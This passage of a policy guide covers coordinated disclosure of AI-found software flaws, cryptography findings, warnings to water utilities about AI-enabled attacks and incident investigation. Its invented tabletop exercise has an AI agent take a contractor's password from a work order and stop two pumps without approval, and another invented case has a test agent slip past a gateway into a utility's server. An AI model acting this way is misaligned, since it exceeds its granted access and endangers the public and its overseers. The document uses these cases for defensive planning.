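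Anthropic also promised to notify government quickly of significant jailbreaks, to share its new safeguards for independent testing, and to provide its threat intelligence reports before publication. These are commitments by one company, and they don't oblige the government to give in return the kind of explanation that Anthropic lacked on 12 June.

### Reporting a flaw, step by step

Defenders ask these models every day to do what the Amazon researchers asked, which was to read code and fix its flaws. When a model finds a real flaw in somebody else's product, the liaison follows the long-established practice of coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Suppose Example AI's model reports that a free software library for opening medical images will run hidden commands if someone opens a specially built file.

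1. Reproduce the flaw. An engineer builds the file, opens it on an isolated machine with the library's current version, and records what happens. The engineer also checks whether an attacker could get such a file to the library in normal use. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, lists similar questions, including whether the finding is merely a bug and whether it lies outside what the project promises to protect against.
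2. Remove duplicates. The model may have described one mistake in the code five times, and another company may have reported it last week. The engineer searches public records of known flaws and the developer's own queue.
3. Rate it. The usual scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, runs from 0 to 10. A person should set the score, because models tend to overrate their findings.
4. Find the maintainer. Most projects publish a private address for security reports. The public list of bugs is the wrong place, since attackers read it. If nobody maintains the library any more, the liaison approaches the companies that build it into their products.
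5. Agree a date for publication. Ninety days is a common limit. An attack already under way justifies a shorter one, and a difficult repair may justify an extension.
6. Check the fix. The engineer opens the original file again with the repaired version, then tries variations, because a hurried repair often blocks one route to a mistake and leaves another open.
7. Publish. The maintainer releases the new version with an advisory that names the affected versions and has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a flaw. Hospitals can then check whether they use the library.

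The report to the maintainer should fit on one page and include the test file, the affected version, the steps to reproduce the problem and, if possible, a suggested fix. It should state that an AI model found the flaw and name the person who confirmed it. A volunteer who has received a dozen invented bugs from chatbots has good reason to ignore another report unless someone vouches for it.

The June order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and willing companies. Its job is to keep scanning efforts from duplicating each other, validate flaws and set priorities for repairs. The Treasury is relatively new to AI, and there is little public information about its role, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The clearinghouse could help most with duplicates, because no developer can see another's queue. To find duplicates,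 it needs the component's name and a short description of the flaw, but rarely a working attack. Since the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, a liaison should send attack code only when someone needs it for a stated purpose, and should tell the maintainer at the same time or earlier.

### Project Glasswing and Firefox

Anthropic has applied this process on the largest scale so far. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software before attackers had comparable tools. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company concluded that the pace of security work now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws rather than find them. According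 to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had begun similar work in February. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's engineers as saying that an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 in Firefox 150, even though Mozilla had already searched the browser once.

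The results for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, looked quite different:

| | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 148 | At least 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Firefox 150 | At least 271 | 271 | 271 |
| More than 1,000 open-source projects, by 22 May | About 23,000 possible flaws, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical | 1,587 of the 1,752 that reviewers had checked | 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had disclosed |

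Reviewers confirmed that 90.6 percent of the model's findings they checked were real flaws, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. One was in wolfSSL, a security library used in billions of devices, and could have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. wolfSSL's maintainers have fixed it.

The model's severity ratings were less reliable. According to the article reposted on longform.social, reviewers confirmed 1,094 findings as high or critical, which is 62.4 percent of those checked and 69 percent of the real ones. The model had therefore overrated the severity of nearly a third of the real flaws. Anthropic applied the 62.4 percent rate to all 6,202 findings and projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The projection holds only if the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, and it will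 be too high if reviewers began with the most convincing ones.

Individual projects can also fare much worse than the average. VulnCheck describes one maintainer who received five findings, of which three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to judge the model's overall accuracy, but the maintainer still had to investigate all of them.

Only 6 percent of the disclosed flaws had a known fix by 22 May. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found this strangely low and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. The low figure partly reflects timing, because the project was only weeks old and many maintainers had held the reports for less than the customary 90 days. Coordinated disclosure is also meant to keep the details of unfixed flaws private. But Schneier is right that outsiders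 can't check totals published without details. A developer can partly solve this by publishing a hash of each report on the day it contacts the maintainer. When it later releases the full report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't changed.

Differences in staffing probably explain the contrast with Firefox better than differences in the flaws. Mozilla asked for the findings and had its own engineers work on them around the clock. Anthropic's 1,596 disclosures went to 281 projects, fewer than six each on average. A paid team can deal with six reports in a week or two, but a volunteer with one free evening a week may need months.

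According to Anthropic's dashboard, quoted in Openwall (2026), 88 of the 97 repaired flaws had a public advisory. Maintainers released repairs for the other nine without one. An administrator who relies on advisories to decide what to install could have missed those repairs and would have had no reason to install them quickly.

### A queue that grows by 380 a month

An example with invented numbers illustrates Anthropic's point about the shift from finding flaws to fixing them. Suppose that developers confirm 500 new flaws a month in a group of open-source projects, after removing duplicates, and the maintainers can fix 120. The backlog grows by 380 a month and reaches 4,560 after a year. If maintainers fix flaws in the order they arrive, a flaw confirmed at that point waits 4,560 / 120 = 38 months.

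Now suppose that 60 of each month's 500 flaws are dangerous, meaning that they are severe and that attackers can reach them from the internet. Ranking by severity and exposure moves those 60 to the front:

| After 12 months | In order of arrival | Dangerous flaws first |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Flaws still open | 4,560 | 4,560 |
| Dangerous flaws still open | About 547 | 0 |

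That is a large improvement for very little money. A flaw's exposure matters as much as its severity. A moderate flaw in the login page of a hospital's patient portal may be more urgent than a critical one in a program that runs only on a locked laboratory machine, which can usually wait.

Ranking doesn't reduce the total number of flaws, however, and it isn't enough once there are more dangerous flaws than maintainers can fix. If 150 of the 500 were dangerous, 30 a month would stay open even under perfect ranking, or 360 after a year. Dangerous flaws that are ranked too low also stay open. If reviewers wrongly mark six of each month's 60 dangerous flaws as minor, those six go to the back of a queue that never clears, and 72 are waiting there after a year. Attackers can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a flaw with a low rank isn't necessarily harmless.

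The total of 120 repairs a month is spread over many projects, and the liaison also can't move people freely between them, because a maintainer who has finished with one library can't easily repair another. So a project with ten dangerous flaws and one volunteer has a backlog even if the average project has none.

The queue also makes a fixed publication date risky. Maintainers who fix 120 flaws a month can fix 360 before the first 90-day deadline. If the developer reports all 500 flaws to them every month and publishes on time, it will soon be publishing hundreds of unfixed flaws. It would do better to send the most dangerous flaws immediately, keep fewer than 360 flaws under deadline at once, and agree with each maintainer on how fast to send the rest. But the developer would then be holding back flaws that an attacker with a similar model may find in the meantime, so maintainers should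 be able to ask for the full list at any time.

The backlog will shrink only if more flaws are repaired or fewer are introduced. A developer whose model finds thousands of flaws can help by paying for engineers, writing and testing proposed fixes, and giving maintainers free use of the model. Stopping the search would make the backlog look smaller, but the software would be no safer. Even after a maintainer repairs the source code, a water company that uses the software remains exposed until it installs the new version, which can take months.

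### Weaknesses in cryptography

This procedure assumes that somebody can fix the flaw within weeks or months. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that secures messages, payments and software updates, and told the US government about them. In early December *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

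The companies replied on 5 December with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause in their search for more weaknesses.

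There is a serious case for restriction. A software library's maintainer can fix a flaw by replacing a few lines of code, but thousands of products may share one encryption method, and replacing it everywhere can take years. Some of the damage is also permanent, because an intelligence service that has stored encrypted messages can read them whenever it learns how, even after everyone has switched methods. Merely naming the weak method would show skilled attackers where to look. One could also argue for pausing the research itself, because if new attacks are found faster than the methods they break can be replaced, each discovery adds another problem that nobody can fix yet.

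*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing down. She wants careful disclosure, but thinks no one can assume the discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by two American companies doesn't stop somebody else from finding the same weakness just as soon, and it leaves defenders less time to prepare.

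Suppose replacing a method takes five years and a rival will find the weakness in two. If the replacement starts today, the method is exposed for three years. If a pause delays the discovery by a year, the replacement also starts a year later, and the method is exposed for four. A pause makes sense only if rivals are so far behind that defenders would still finish first, or if rivals would learn of the weakness mainly from the American work. The second possibility is a much stronger reason to guard the findings closely, which the companies say they are doing, than to stop the research.

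Secrecy also does harm, because nobody will replace a weak encryption method without being told to. Letting the NSA alone decide when to tell people is awkward, because it both protects American systems and reads foreign communications, and a weakness is most useful for reading them while few people know about it. NIST, which sets the US government's encryption standards, has a clearer interest in replacing a weak method.

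A liaison could adapt the usual disclosure steps to these findings. A few independent cryptographers would check the result under a confidentiality agreement. NIST and the makers of the most widely used products would take the place of the maintainer and would agree with the developer on a date for each stage. The first public notice could advise everyone to move to a specific replacement by a set year, and the proof that the old method is weak could follow once the most important systems had moved.

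## Working with the operators of power, water, health care and other essential services

A software company can often install a fix within a day of learning about a flaw, but a water utility may have to wait months. A liaison who doesn't understand the reasons for this delay will send the utility warnings it can't use.

The wait mostly affects operational technology (OT), the computers that control pumps, valves, turbines and other physical equipment. Restarting the controller that doses chlorine can halt drinking water treatment, so many plants change control software only during a planned shutdown once or twice a year. Hospitals have a similar problem with scanners that are booked all week.

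Operators keep control equipment for 15 or 20 years if it still works, so some of it runs on software that its maker no longer patches. Some accepts commands from any machine on the same network, because its designers never expected an outsider to reach that network. A security scan that is harmless in an office can crash this equipment.

An operator often can't decide alone to install an update. The supplier that built the control system usually wants to test each update first, and may refuse to support a plant that installs one without its approval. At a small utility, the person who would install the update may also repair burst mains.

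Suppose the supplier takes three months to approve a repair and the plant shuts down once a year. If approval is equally likely to come at any time of year, the average wait for the next shutdown is six months. The repair then takes nine months on average and 15 at worst. Meanwhile, the operator needs a "compensating control", a measure that makes the flaw harder to reach without changing the faulty software, such as closing a remote connection.

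### What the British and American warnings claim

Two official warnings from late 2026 suggest that nine months is too long. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving tools, most prominently Artex, that run AI agents against a network and were meant for authorised security testing. These tools are fast, thorough and cheap to run. They are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, but the NCSC warned that later ones may be stealthier.

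The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting was new and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Installing updates promptly is one of the main good practices, so this is less reassuring for a plant that can't do it. Martin reports no figure for the rise.

Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Both statements can be true if attackers are mostly using AI on old weaknesses, such as forgotten passwords. In *Cyber chief*, a November news release, the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

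The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of 5 December, describes AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world in several critical infrastructure sectors. The notice lists about 100 IP addresses and some signs of Artex, such as sudden bursts of automated requests. Skinner (2026) points out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI didn't identify the agencies attacked or the people responsible, and announced no arrests. The notice's technical details concern web portals, sign-in services and cloud accounts, and describe no attack that reached physical equipment such as a pump or turbine.

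The FBI advises organisations to revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, because AI-enabled attacks move faster than people can respond. This advice suits an office better than a plant. In a treatment works, automatically isolating the wrong machine could leave operators unable to see the process. A utility could automate only the disconnection of its office network from its plant network, once it has tested that the plant runs without the link, and leave the other responses to the people on shift.

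### A warning that an operator can use

An operator needs to know which equipment is at risk, what to do without patching, how urgent it is and whom to ring. Here is an invented warning to water utilities:

> **TLP:GREEN, Thursday 19 November 2026**
> **Act today: Examplecom modems at pump stations**
>
> **Equipment:** Examplecom M200 and M210 mobile modems. The model number is on the front label.
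>
> **What is happening:** Since 9 November, criminals have used AI agents to log in to these modems with the factory password. From there they can send commands to the pump controller.
>
> **Today, without stopping any pump:** Change the factory password. If you can't, unplug the modem. You will lose remote alarms from that station, so send somebody to check it every four hours.
>
> **At your next planned shutdown:** Install modem software 4.2, which removes the factory password. Ask your control system supplier first.
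>
> **If you find a login you don't recognise:** Unplug the network cable but leave the power on, because a restart erases the log. Then ring us.
>
> **Call:** The ISAC duty desk, at any hour, on the number in your membership pack.

The warning separates the measures the plant can take today from those that have to wait for a shutdown, and it states how each one will disrupt the plant. A technician who unplugs a modem without knowing that this also disables the alarms may cause the failure that the warning was meant to prevent. The warning barely mentions AI, because the technician would do the same things if a person, rather than an AI, had typed the password.

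Security firms that specialise in industrial sites already write in roughly this way. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) includes measures, such as separating the plant network from the office, under a heading for readers who can't fix the problem yet. But the firm worked from a news story and told readers that its source named no products. The FBI's notice of the same date lists Microsoft sign-in services, Exchange email and Oracle's personnel software among the systems attackers probed. Anyone who rewrites a warning should link to the original and check it for details that an intermediate version dropped.

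### From a developer to a small water utility

WaterISAC, the information sharing centre for American water utilities, regularly passes on and interprets federal guidance. On 3 September 2026 the NSA published a guide to basic security measures that work against AI-assisted attackers. The guide is particularly for the military and its contractors, according to the press release (NSA, 2026). It starts with "Tier 0", immediate actions that include listing everything on the network, strengthening logins and patching. The NSA cautioned that the measures don't cover every route of attack.

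A week later, WaterISAC's *NSA Releases Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene to Counter AI-Enhanced Targeting* (2026) relayed the guide and added a paragraph by its own analyst. The analyst explained that the weaknesses the NSA described, such as networks with no boundary between office and plant, also recur in water systems. The analyst recommended Tier 0 as a starting checklist for utilities with little money and directed them to the appendices on network inventory and common misconfigurations. This paragraph is the most useful part of the relay because a water manager would otherwise have had little reason to open a document written for defence contractors.

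Seven days is a reasonable delay for general guidance, but far too long for an attack in progress. The invented modem warning could easily take as long. In this version of events, Example AI's analysts discover on a Monday at 10:00 that criminals are using its model to attack the modems:

| Step | Hours taken | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's liaison confirms the facts and writes to CISA on Monday at 16:00 | 6 | Nobody recognises the modem as plant equipment, or the liaison chooses too strict a TLP label |
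| CISA asks the manufacturer which models have the weakness and alerts the ISAC on Wednesday at 11:00 | 43 | The manufacturer doesn't answer, or CISA is short of analysts |
| The ISAC adds measures for water plants and emails its members on Thursday at 09:00 | 22 | The utility isn't a member, or its registered contact has retired |
| The utility's only technician, busy with a burst main, reads the email the next Monday at 08:00 | 95 | The email looks like the 30 other advisories in the inbox |
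| The contractor who installed the modems confirms that the utility has three, and the technician changes the passwords by 14:00 | 6 | The contractor has no record of what it installed |

The whole process takes 172 hours, and the message sits in the last inbox for 95 of them, or 55 percent. A phone call to the utility's control room on Thursday morning would have saved nearly four days. The developer could also have written to CISA and the ISAC at the same time, so the ISAC could draft its advice while CISA checked the models.

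CISA is a likely place for a delay because it was still recovering from staff cuts in October (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). On 2 November its acting director, Nick Andersen, sent agency leaders an internal memo with priorities for the coming year. These include leading national cyber defence and protecting key infrastructure, and CISA also wants to understand risky dependencies between sectors (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). The memo also sets out what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats*).

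The memo gives those tasks to CISA's leaders. Operators and developers still have to find out for themselves who at the agency would handle an urgent warning. An operator's liaison can use CISA's interest in how services depend on one another as a reason to get in touch, for example to report that two hospitals and a power station rely on the same pumping station.

### Ringing the operator directly

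If an agent has entered a utility's server, the developer should phone that utility. Every intermediary adds hours, and none of them has the developer's logs. A direct call also lets the two sides correct each other's mistakes immediately.

Contacting operators directly works badly when many of them share a weakness. If 400 utilities use the same vulnerable modem and each call takes 20 minutes, including finding the number, the calls would take about 133 hours, or more than 13 hours for each of ten callers. Many of the people they reached would suspect fraud. The developer's staff also probably don't know what happens to a pump station when somebody unplugs its modem. An ISAC can reach its members with one message from a sender they know, and its analysts can remove advice that would be dangerous in a plant.

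An ISAC reaches only its members, and a short-staffed one may be closed at night. CISA, state regulators and the equipment's manufacturer can reach some of the operators who aren't members. When operators share a weakness, the developer should therefore start by alerting the ISAC and CISA together, and call only the operators it knows are under attack. It should tell both the ISAC and CISA about those calls so that they can vouch for the caller.

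Developers can make the calls easier by meeting operators beforehand. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that a gathering of utility companies drew participants from 40 states and Washington, D.C., who together serve more than half of the US population. That is a good start for a contact register, but a few large companies can serve half the population, so utilities with only one technician may have been largely absent.

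### Access to defensive models

The same announcement, on 3 September, launched the largest scheme so far to give operators AI models for defence. OpenAI committed $1 billion, mostly for operators and other organisations with small security budgets, and wants it used within six months. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the money will come as subsidised access, training and technical support. One tier of the Daybreak programme covers ordinary defensive work, while approved organisations can get specialised models for more sensitive tasks. OpenAI's pilot with the ISAC for state and local governments will train a first group of public sector and water system staff.

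Some evidence suggests that this can help a running plant. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use and technical help. OpenAI reports that their teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes without interrupting water service. It doesn't say how many utilities took part or how long the repairs took, so it is hard to know whether a typical small utility could do the same.

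The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems. If they split the whole billion evenly, each would get $20,000 worth of help. That would buy a great deal of model use, but it wouldn't pay an engineer for a year to act on the results. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro proposed in April 2026 that Congress add a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, asks Congress to fund the defensive work of local utilities, among others, and that money could pay for people as well.

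Many small operators will never use such a model themselves. TechInformed notes that OpenAI's plan relies on managed security providers and other intermediaries to reach hospitals, school districts and water utilities, and that this moves some of the risk to those firms. A provider with remote access to 50 utilities is an attractive target because one break-in could give an attacker access to all 50. The utility's liaison should ask which of the provider's staff can use the model on the utility's systems, and whether the provider logs everything it does there.

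Whoever runs the model should try it on a spare controller or a copy of the configuration files before using it on a live plant. OpenAI trained its security model *GPT‑6 Cyber*, released on 5 November, to stay within the scope its users set. That helps, but an old controller can crash even during a test that stays within scope.

### The open letter and the pace of repair

A week before it launched the scheme, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter that warns that little time remains before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies joined it, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies asked every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident and to fix its most dangerous weaknesses first. They asked governments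 to pay for the defence of essential services that lack staff or money, and developers to provide models, funding and practical support.

The letter's timetable is a poor fit for industrial equipment. At the nine-month average above, a utility that used OpenAI's subsidised models to find a flaw in October 2026 would install the repair in July 2027, after the subsidised period had ended around March. Faster discovery could even make things worse for a while. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. A plant with one shutdown a year would have to test and install all these updates in a few days.

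The signatories partly anticipated this. Where a patch would disrupt an essential service, they ask the operator to apply compensating controls and verify that they work. They also want security companies to help equipment makers and control-system installers issue interim guidance. For most plants, those two requests matter more than the rest of the letter. If the NCSC is right that attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses, a utility should spend its first months closing unused remote connections, changing factory passwords and separating plant networks from office networks. It can do most of that without a shutdown, and it doesn't need a frontier model to find weaknesses such as unchanged passwords.

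On 21 October, OpenAI followed the letter with proposals for legislation in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. OpenAI urges governments to give defenders advanced AI before similar hacking abilities become widely available. Under its proposals, governments would require developers, companies that host models, companies that build services on them and users of those services to secure the systems they control. Governments would also help to modernise cyber defences and strengthen public institutions. OpenAI cites the Hugging Face incident in support.

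These proposals are not binding. They would also expand the market for products that OpenAI sells, though that doesn't make them wrong. The word "users" is difficult for operators because it would include a small utility that buys an AI service. A duty to secure old controllers would be hard to meet without funding, and even with it, repair times would depend on suppliers and shutdowns. A fair rule would accept a tested compensating control until the next planned shutdown.

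### The operator's own liaison

The utility's liaison has to know where AI is already in use. This is harder than it sounds, because suppliers add AI features to products the utility bought years ago. An inventory should cover each service that can take actions, and record:

- the supplier, and the developer whose model the service runs on
- what the service can read, and what it can change
- the accounts and passwords it uses
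- how to disconnect it, and who may do so at night
- what staff do instead when it is off.

The second item deserves the closest look. To guard against prompt injection, the FBI advises that any internal tool that reads outside material, such as emails or invoices, should need a person's approval to make payments, alter records or change settings. Operators will often find during an inventory that a tool breaks this rule because somebody installed it, for convenience, with an account that had more access than it needed.

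The next task is to get terms for notice into supplier contracts. A utility could ask for these:

- a call within one hour if the service takes an action nobody instructed, or if someone else may have gained control of it
- an emergency number that reaches an engineer at any hour
- 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the underlying model, and notice of a withdrawal as soon as the supplier hears of it
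- logs of the service's actions, kept for a year and delivered within four hours of a request
- the right to disconnect the service at any time without a penalty
- the same duties for subcontractors, including the model's developer where possible.

A utility with 3,000 customers has little power to insist on contract terms. It can start by asking for the emergency number and the right to disconnect, which cost the supplier almost nothing, and ask its ISAC or state association to negotiate the rest for many members at once. Any version of the contract needs a careful definition of the events the supplier must report. If it requires notice only of a "security breach", the supplier can decline to report that its own agent changed a pump setting, because nobody broke in.

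No contract can guarantee that a model will stay available. Customers of Anthropic's Fable 5 lost access to it in June 2026 because of the export order. A second AI supplier is a useful fallback only if its service runs on a different developer's model, so the inventory should show whose model each service uses. The final fallback for anything that affects the physical process has to be a person with written instructions. Staff forget how to do a job that software has done for two years, so the utility should run one shift every few months with the service off.

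### A tabletop exercise, hour by hour

In July 2025 the research organisation RAND published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). It covers a much larger emergency, in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI. The paper recommends that developers write escalation protocols, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures that work quickly. It also recommends that governments agree with developers on a definition of loss of control, improve information sharing and consider compulsory reporting, and that AI safety institutes help governments and developers coordinate across sectors.

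Somani and colleagues worry about disruption to essential services, but their main recommendations give the operators of those services no specific task. They also found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. An operator can set its own threshold based on the effect on the plant. For example, if an AI service changes a setting without approval, staff disconnect it and take manual control.

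The following invented exercise tests that rule. A water utility buys an AI service from a supplier, which runs it on Example AI's model. The service uses electricity prices to suggest a timetable for two pumps, and an operator then approves the timetable. The players are the night operator, the manager, the utility's liaison and someone from the supplier.

| Saturday | What the organiser announces | What the players have to decide |
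|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Both pumps have stopped and the reservoir is falling. Nobody approved a new timetable. The log shows a command from the maintenance contractor's account | Whether the night operator may disconnect the AI service without asking anyone |
| 03:00 | The operator has restarted one pump by hand. The other needs an electrician. The contractor says that none of its staff was logged in | Whether this is a burglar or the AI service, and whom to ring first |
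| 04:00 | The supplier finds that the agent read the contractor's password in a work order and used it to carry out its own timetable. The supplier offers to reconnect the service with new instructions | Whether to accept, and who will warn the supplier's other customers |
| 05:00 | Example AI suspends the model for all customers | What else at the utility has just stopped working |
| 06:00 | Morning demand begins. A radio station asks whether the water is safe | What the utility can truthfully say, and which authorities it has to notify |
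| 07:00 | The day shift arrives | What the night shift has to hand over in writing |

The real deadline is when the reservoir falls to the level reserved for firefighting. Suppose it holds 2,400 cubic metres above that level and, with both pumps off, loses 200 an hour at night and 500 an hour from 06:00. It would reach the reserve at 09:12. One pump supplies 200 cubic metres an hour, so restarting it at 03:00 would hold the level steady until 06:00 and delay the deadline to 13:20, giving the electrician about four more hours.

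At 02:00 the operator should disconnect the service at once rather than look for the manager first, because the search would use up water and a needless disconnection would waste only a little electricity. At 03:00 the players should say that they don't yet know who gave the command and don't need to. They close the contractor's account, save the logs and ring the supplier's emergency number. If the supplier insists that the model is working normally, the liaison asks for the record of the agent's actions instead of arguing about the model.

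The players should refuse the offer at 04:00, though it is tempting because everyone is tired. New instructions don't remove the password from the work order or prove that the agent has no other passwords. The supplier should warn its own customers, but the utility's liaison also sends the ISAC a short warning in case the supplier's customer list is out of date. The announcement at 05:00 tests the inventory, because the same model might also draft the laboratory's reports and answer the customer telephone line. If the players discover this only when customers complain, they have found a gap in the inventory.

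Low pressure can let dirty water into the pipes, although a falling reservoir doesn't contaminate water by itself. The utility shouldn't tell the radio station the water is safe until somebody has checked the pressure and chlorine, but it can say when the results will be ready. Meanwhile, the liaison starts the reporting calendar. The 07:00 handover should cover the state of each pump, the time of the next reservoir reading, the accounts the team has closed and every call somebody has promised to return.

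The organiser should note how long the players took to disconnect the service, to reach a person at the supplier and to list everything that used the model. Nobody should touch the real pumps during the exercise, but the players should call the supplier's real number. The organiser should first warn the supplier's duty staff that a test will come sometime that week. If nobody answers at four in the morning, the utility has found a gap in the supplier's cover that it could not have found by reading the contract.

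## Learning from incidents: investigations, liability and proof that the post works

An emergency usually ends before anyone knows what caused it. The engineers want to restart their tests, the affected company wants its technician back, and both companies' servers will soon overwrite their old logs. The liaison still has to make sure that somebody finds the cause, others hear about it and the promised repairs get done.

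### After the danger has passed

According to Hoefer's summary of the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, analyse the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Engineers do most of this, but they saw the event only from inside the company. The liaison has a record of every call, every version of each notice, and whatever the affected party found on its own machines.

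The first step is to stop automatic deletion at both the developer and the affected company. In the invented case of the agent that logged in to a water company's server on Thursday 5 November, Example AI needs to keep the agent's logs and instructions, the gateway settings from that night, and the exact version of the model. Developers replace versions often, and nobody can rerun the test without the right one. The copies should be stored where the team under review can't edit them.

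Reconstructing an incident means matching two sets of records. Suppose Example AI's logs record a login at 23:14 and the water company's server records one at 23:18. These could be two separate logins, or the same login recorded by a server whose clock is four minutes fast. The liaison asks the administrator to compare the server's clock with a reliable one, because a wrong guess would either send investigators looking for an intrusion that never happened or make them miss a real one.

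The after-action report then has to explain how the agent escaped, why the gateway let it through on Thursday after blocking the attempt on Monday, and why nobody acted on Monday's alarm. If the alarm went to a queue that an engineer reads once a week, a better gateway alone won't solve the problem. The report should also record what worked, such as the measures that stopped the agent within 11 minutes, so that nobody removes them later to save money. Every promised repair needs an owner, a deadline and a test to confirm that it works.

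Few readers need the whole report. Other developers get a description of the agent's method. Other water utilities get a description of the traces it left and a reminder to check public code for passwords. The water company should get everything that concerns its own systems.

When an engineer's task list marks a problem "fixed", it often means only that somebody changed something. To confirm the repair, someone from another team replays the agent's commands against a sealed copy of the new gateway, then repeats this three months later in case another change has reopened the hole. The liaison tells the water company the result and when the tests will resume.

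### GovAI's case for independent investigation

In all of this, the developer investigates itself. GovAI, an AI governance think tank, argued in September 2026 that current rules don't reliably ensure that anyone reports serious incidents, investigates them independently or uses the findings to make the whole industry safer. Its main example is the Hugging Face hack, where a voluntary investigation produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because its scope was narrow. EU rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

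GovAI makes seven recommendations, and the invented case shows roughly what each would change:

| Recommendation | Effect in the water company's case |
|---|---|
| Extend compulsory reporting to near-misses | An authority hears about Monday's blocked attempt |
| Include training, evaluation and internal use | Example AI can't leave the event out because the agent was only under test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses | Outsiders examine the gateway, if the event counts as serious enough |
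| Require more reliable attribution of agents | The water company can find out sooner whose agent it was |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The instructions and gateway settings survive, whatever the company's habits |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Example AI can admit that nobody read Monday's alarm with less fear of the consequences |
| Require repair plans, follow-up and shared lessons | Somebody outside checks the repair, and other developers learn the trick |

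LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* supports part of this diagnosis. The institute finds "key limitations" in the EU reporting duty and wants regulators to interpret it in light of its purpose, so that events like the Hugging Face hack don't go unreported. It also notes that the Act lets EU regulators share what they learn with their American counterparts.

Developers have good reasons to worry about outside investigators. Attackers could follow a precise account of how an agent got through a gateway until everyone with the same gateway has repaired it. The account may also expose an unreleased model or the layout of the water company's network. These risks justify limiting who reads the full account, but they don't justify keeping investigators out, because an investigator bound by confidentiality can see everything and publish only the findings.

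The worry about premature conclusions is harder to answer, because outsiders under public pressure may settle on a cause too early. Air accident investigators deal with this by reporting the facts first and the causes later. International rules call for a preliminary report within 30 days, which normally sets out what happened, and the explanation of why it happened can take a year or more. A developer could accept the same schedule, since needing time to find the cause doesn't justify withholding the facts it already has.

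GovAI's argument is stronger for serious incidents, because a company that limits the scope of its own investigation can avoid the most awkward question. Independently investigating every near-miss would be far too expensive, and investigating a sample would be enough.

It is less clear who would investigate. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposed an independent agency modelled partly on the boards that investigate transport accidents, but the US government has no such agency for AI. CAISSI has the technical staff, but its informal reporting to the White House has raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) suggests a private mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, that would enforce standards and arrange peer review of incidents.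 Because these developers would pay for each other's accidents, they would have a strong reason to find the causes but a weaker reason to publish them.

### What aviation's near-miss reports offer

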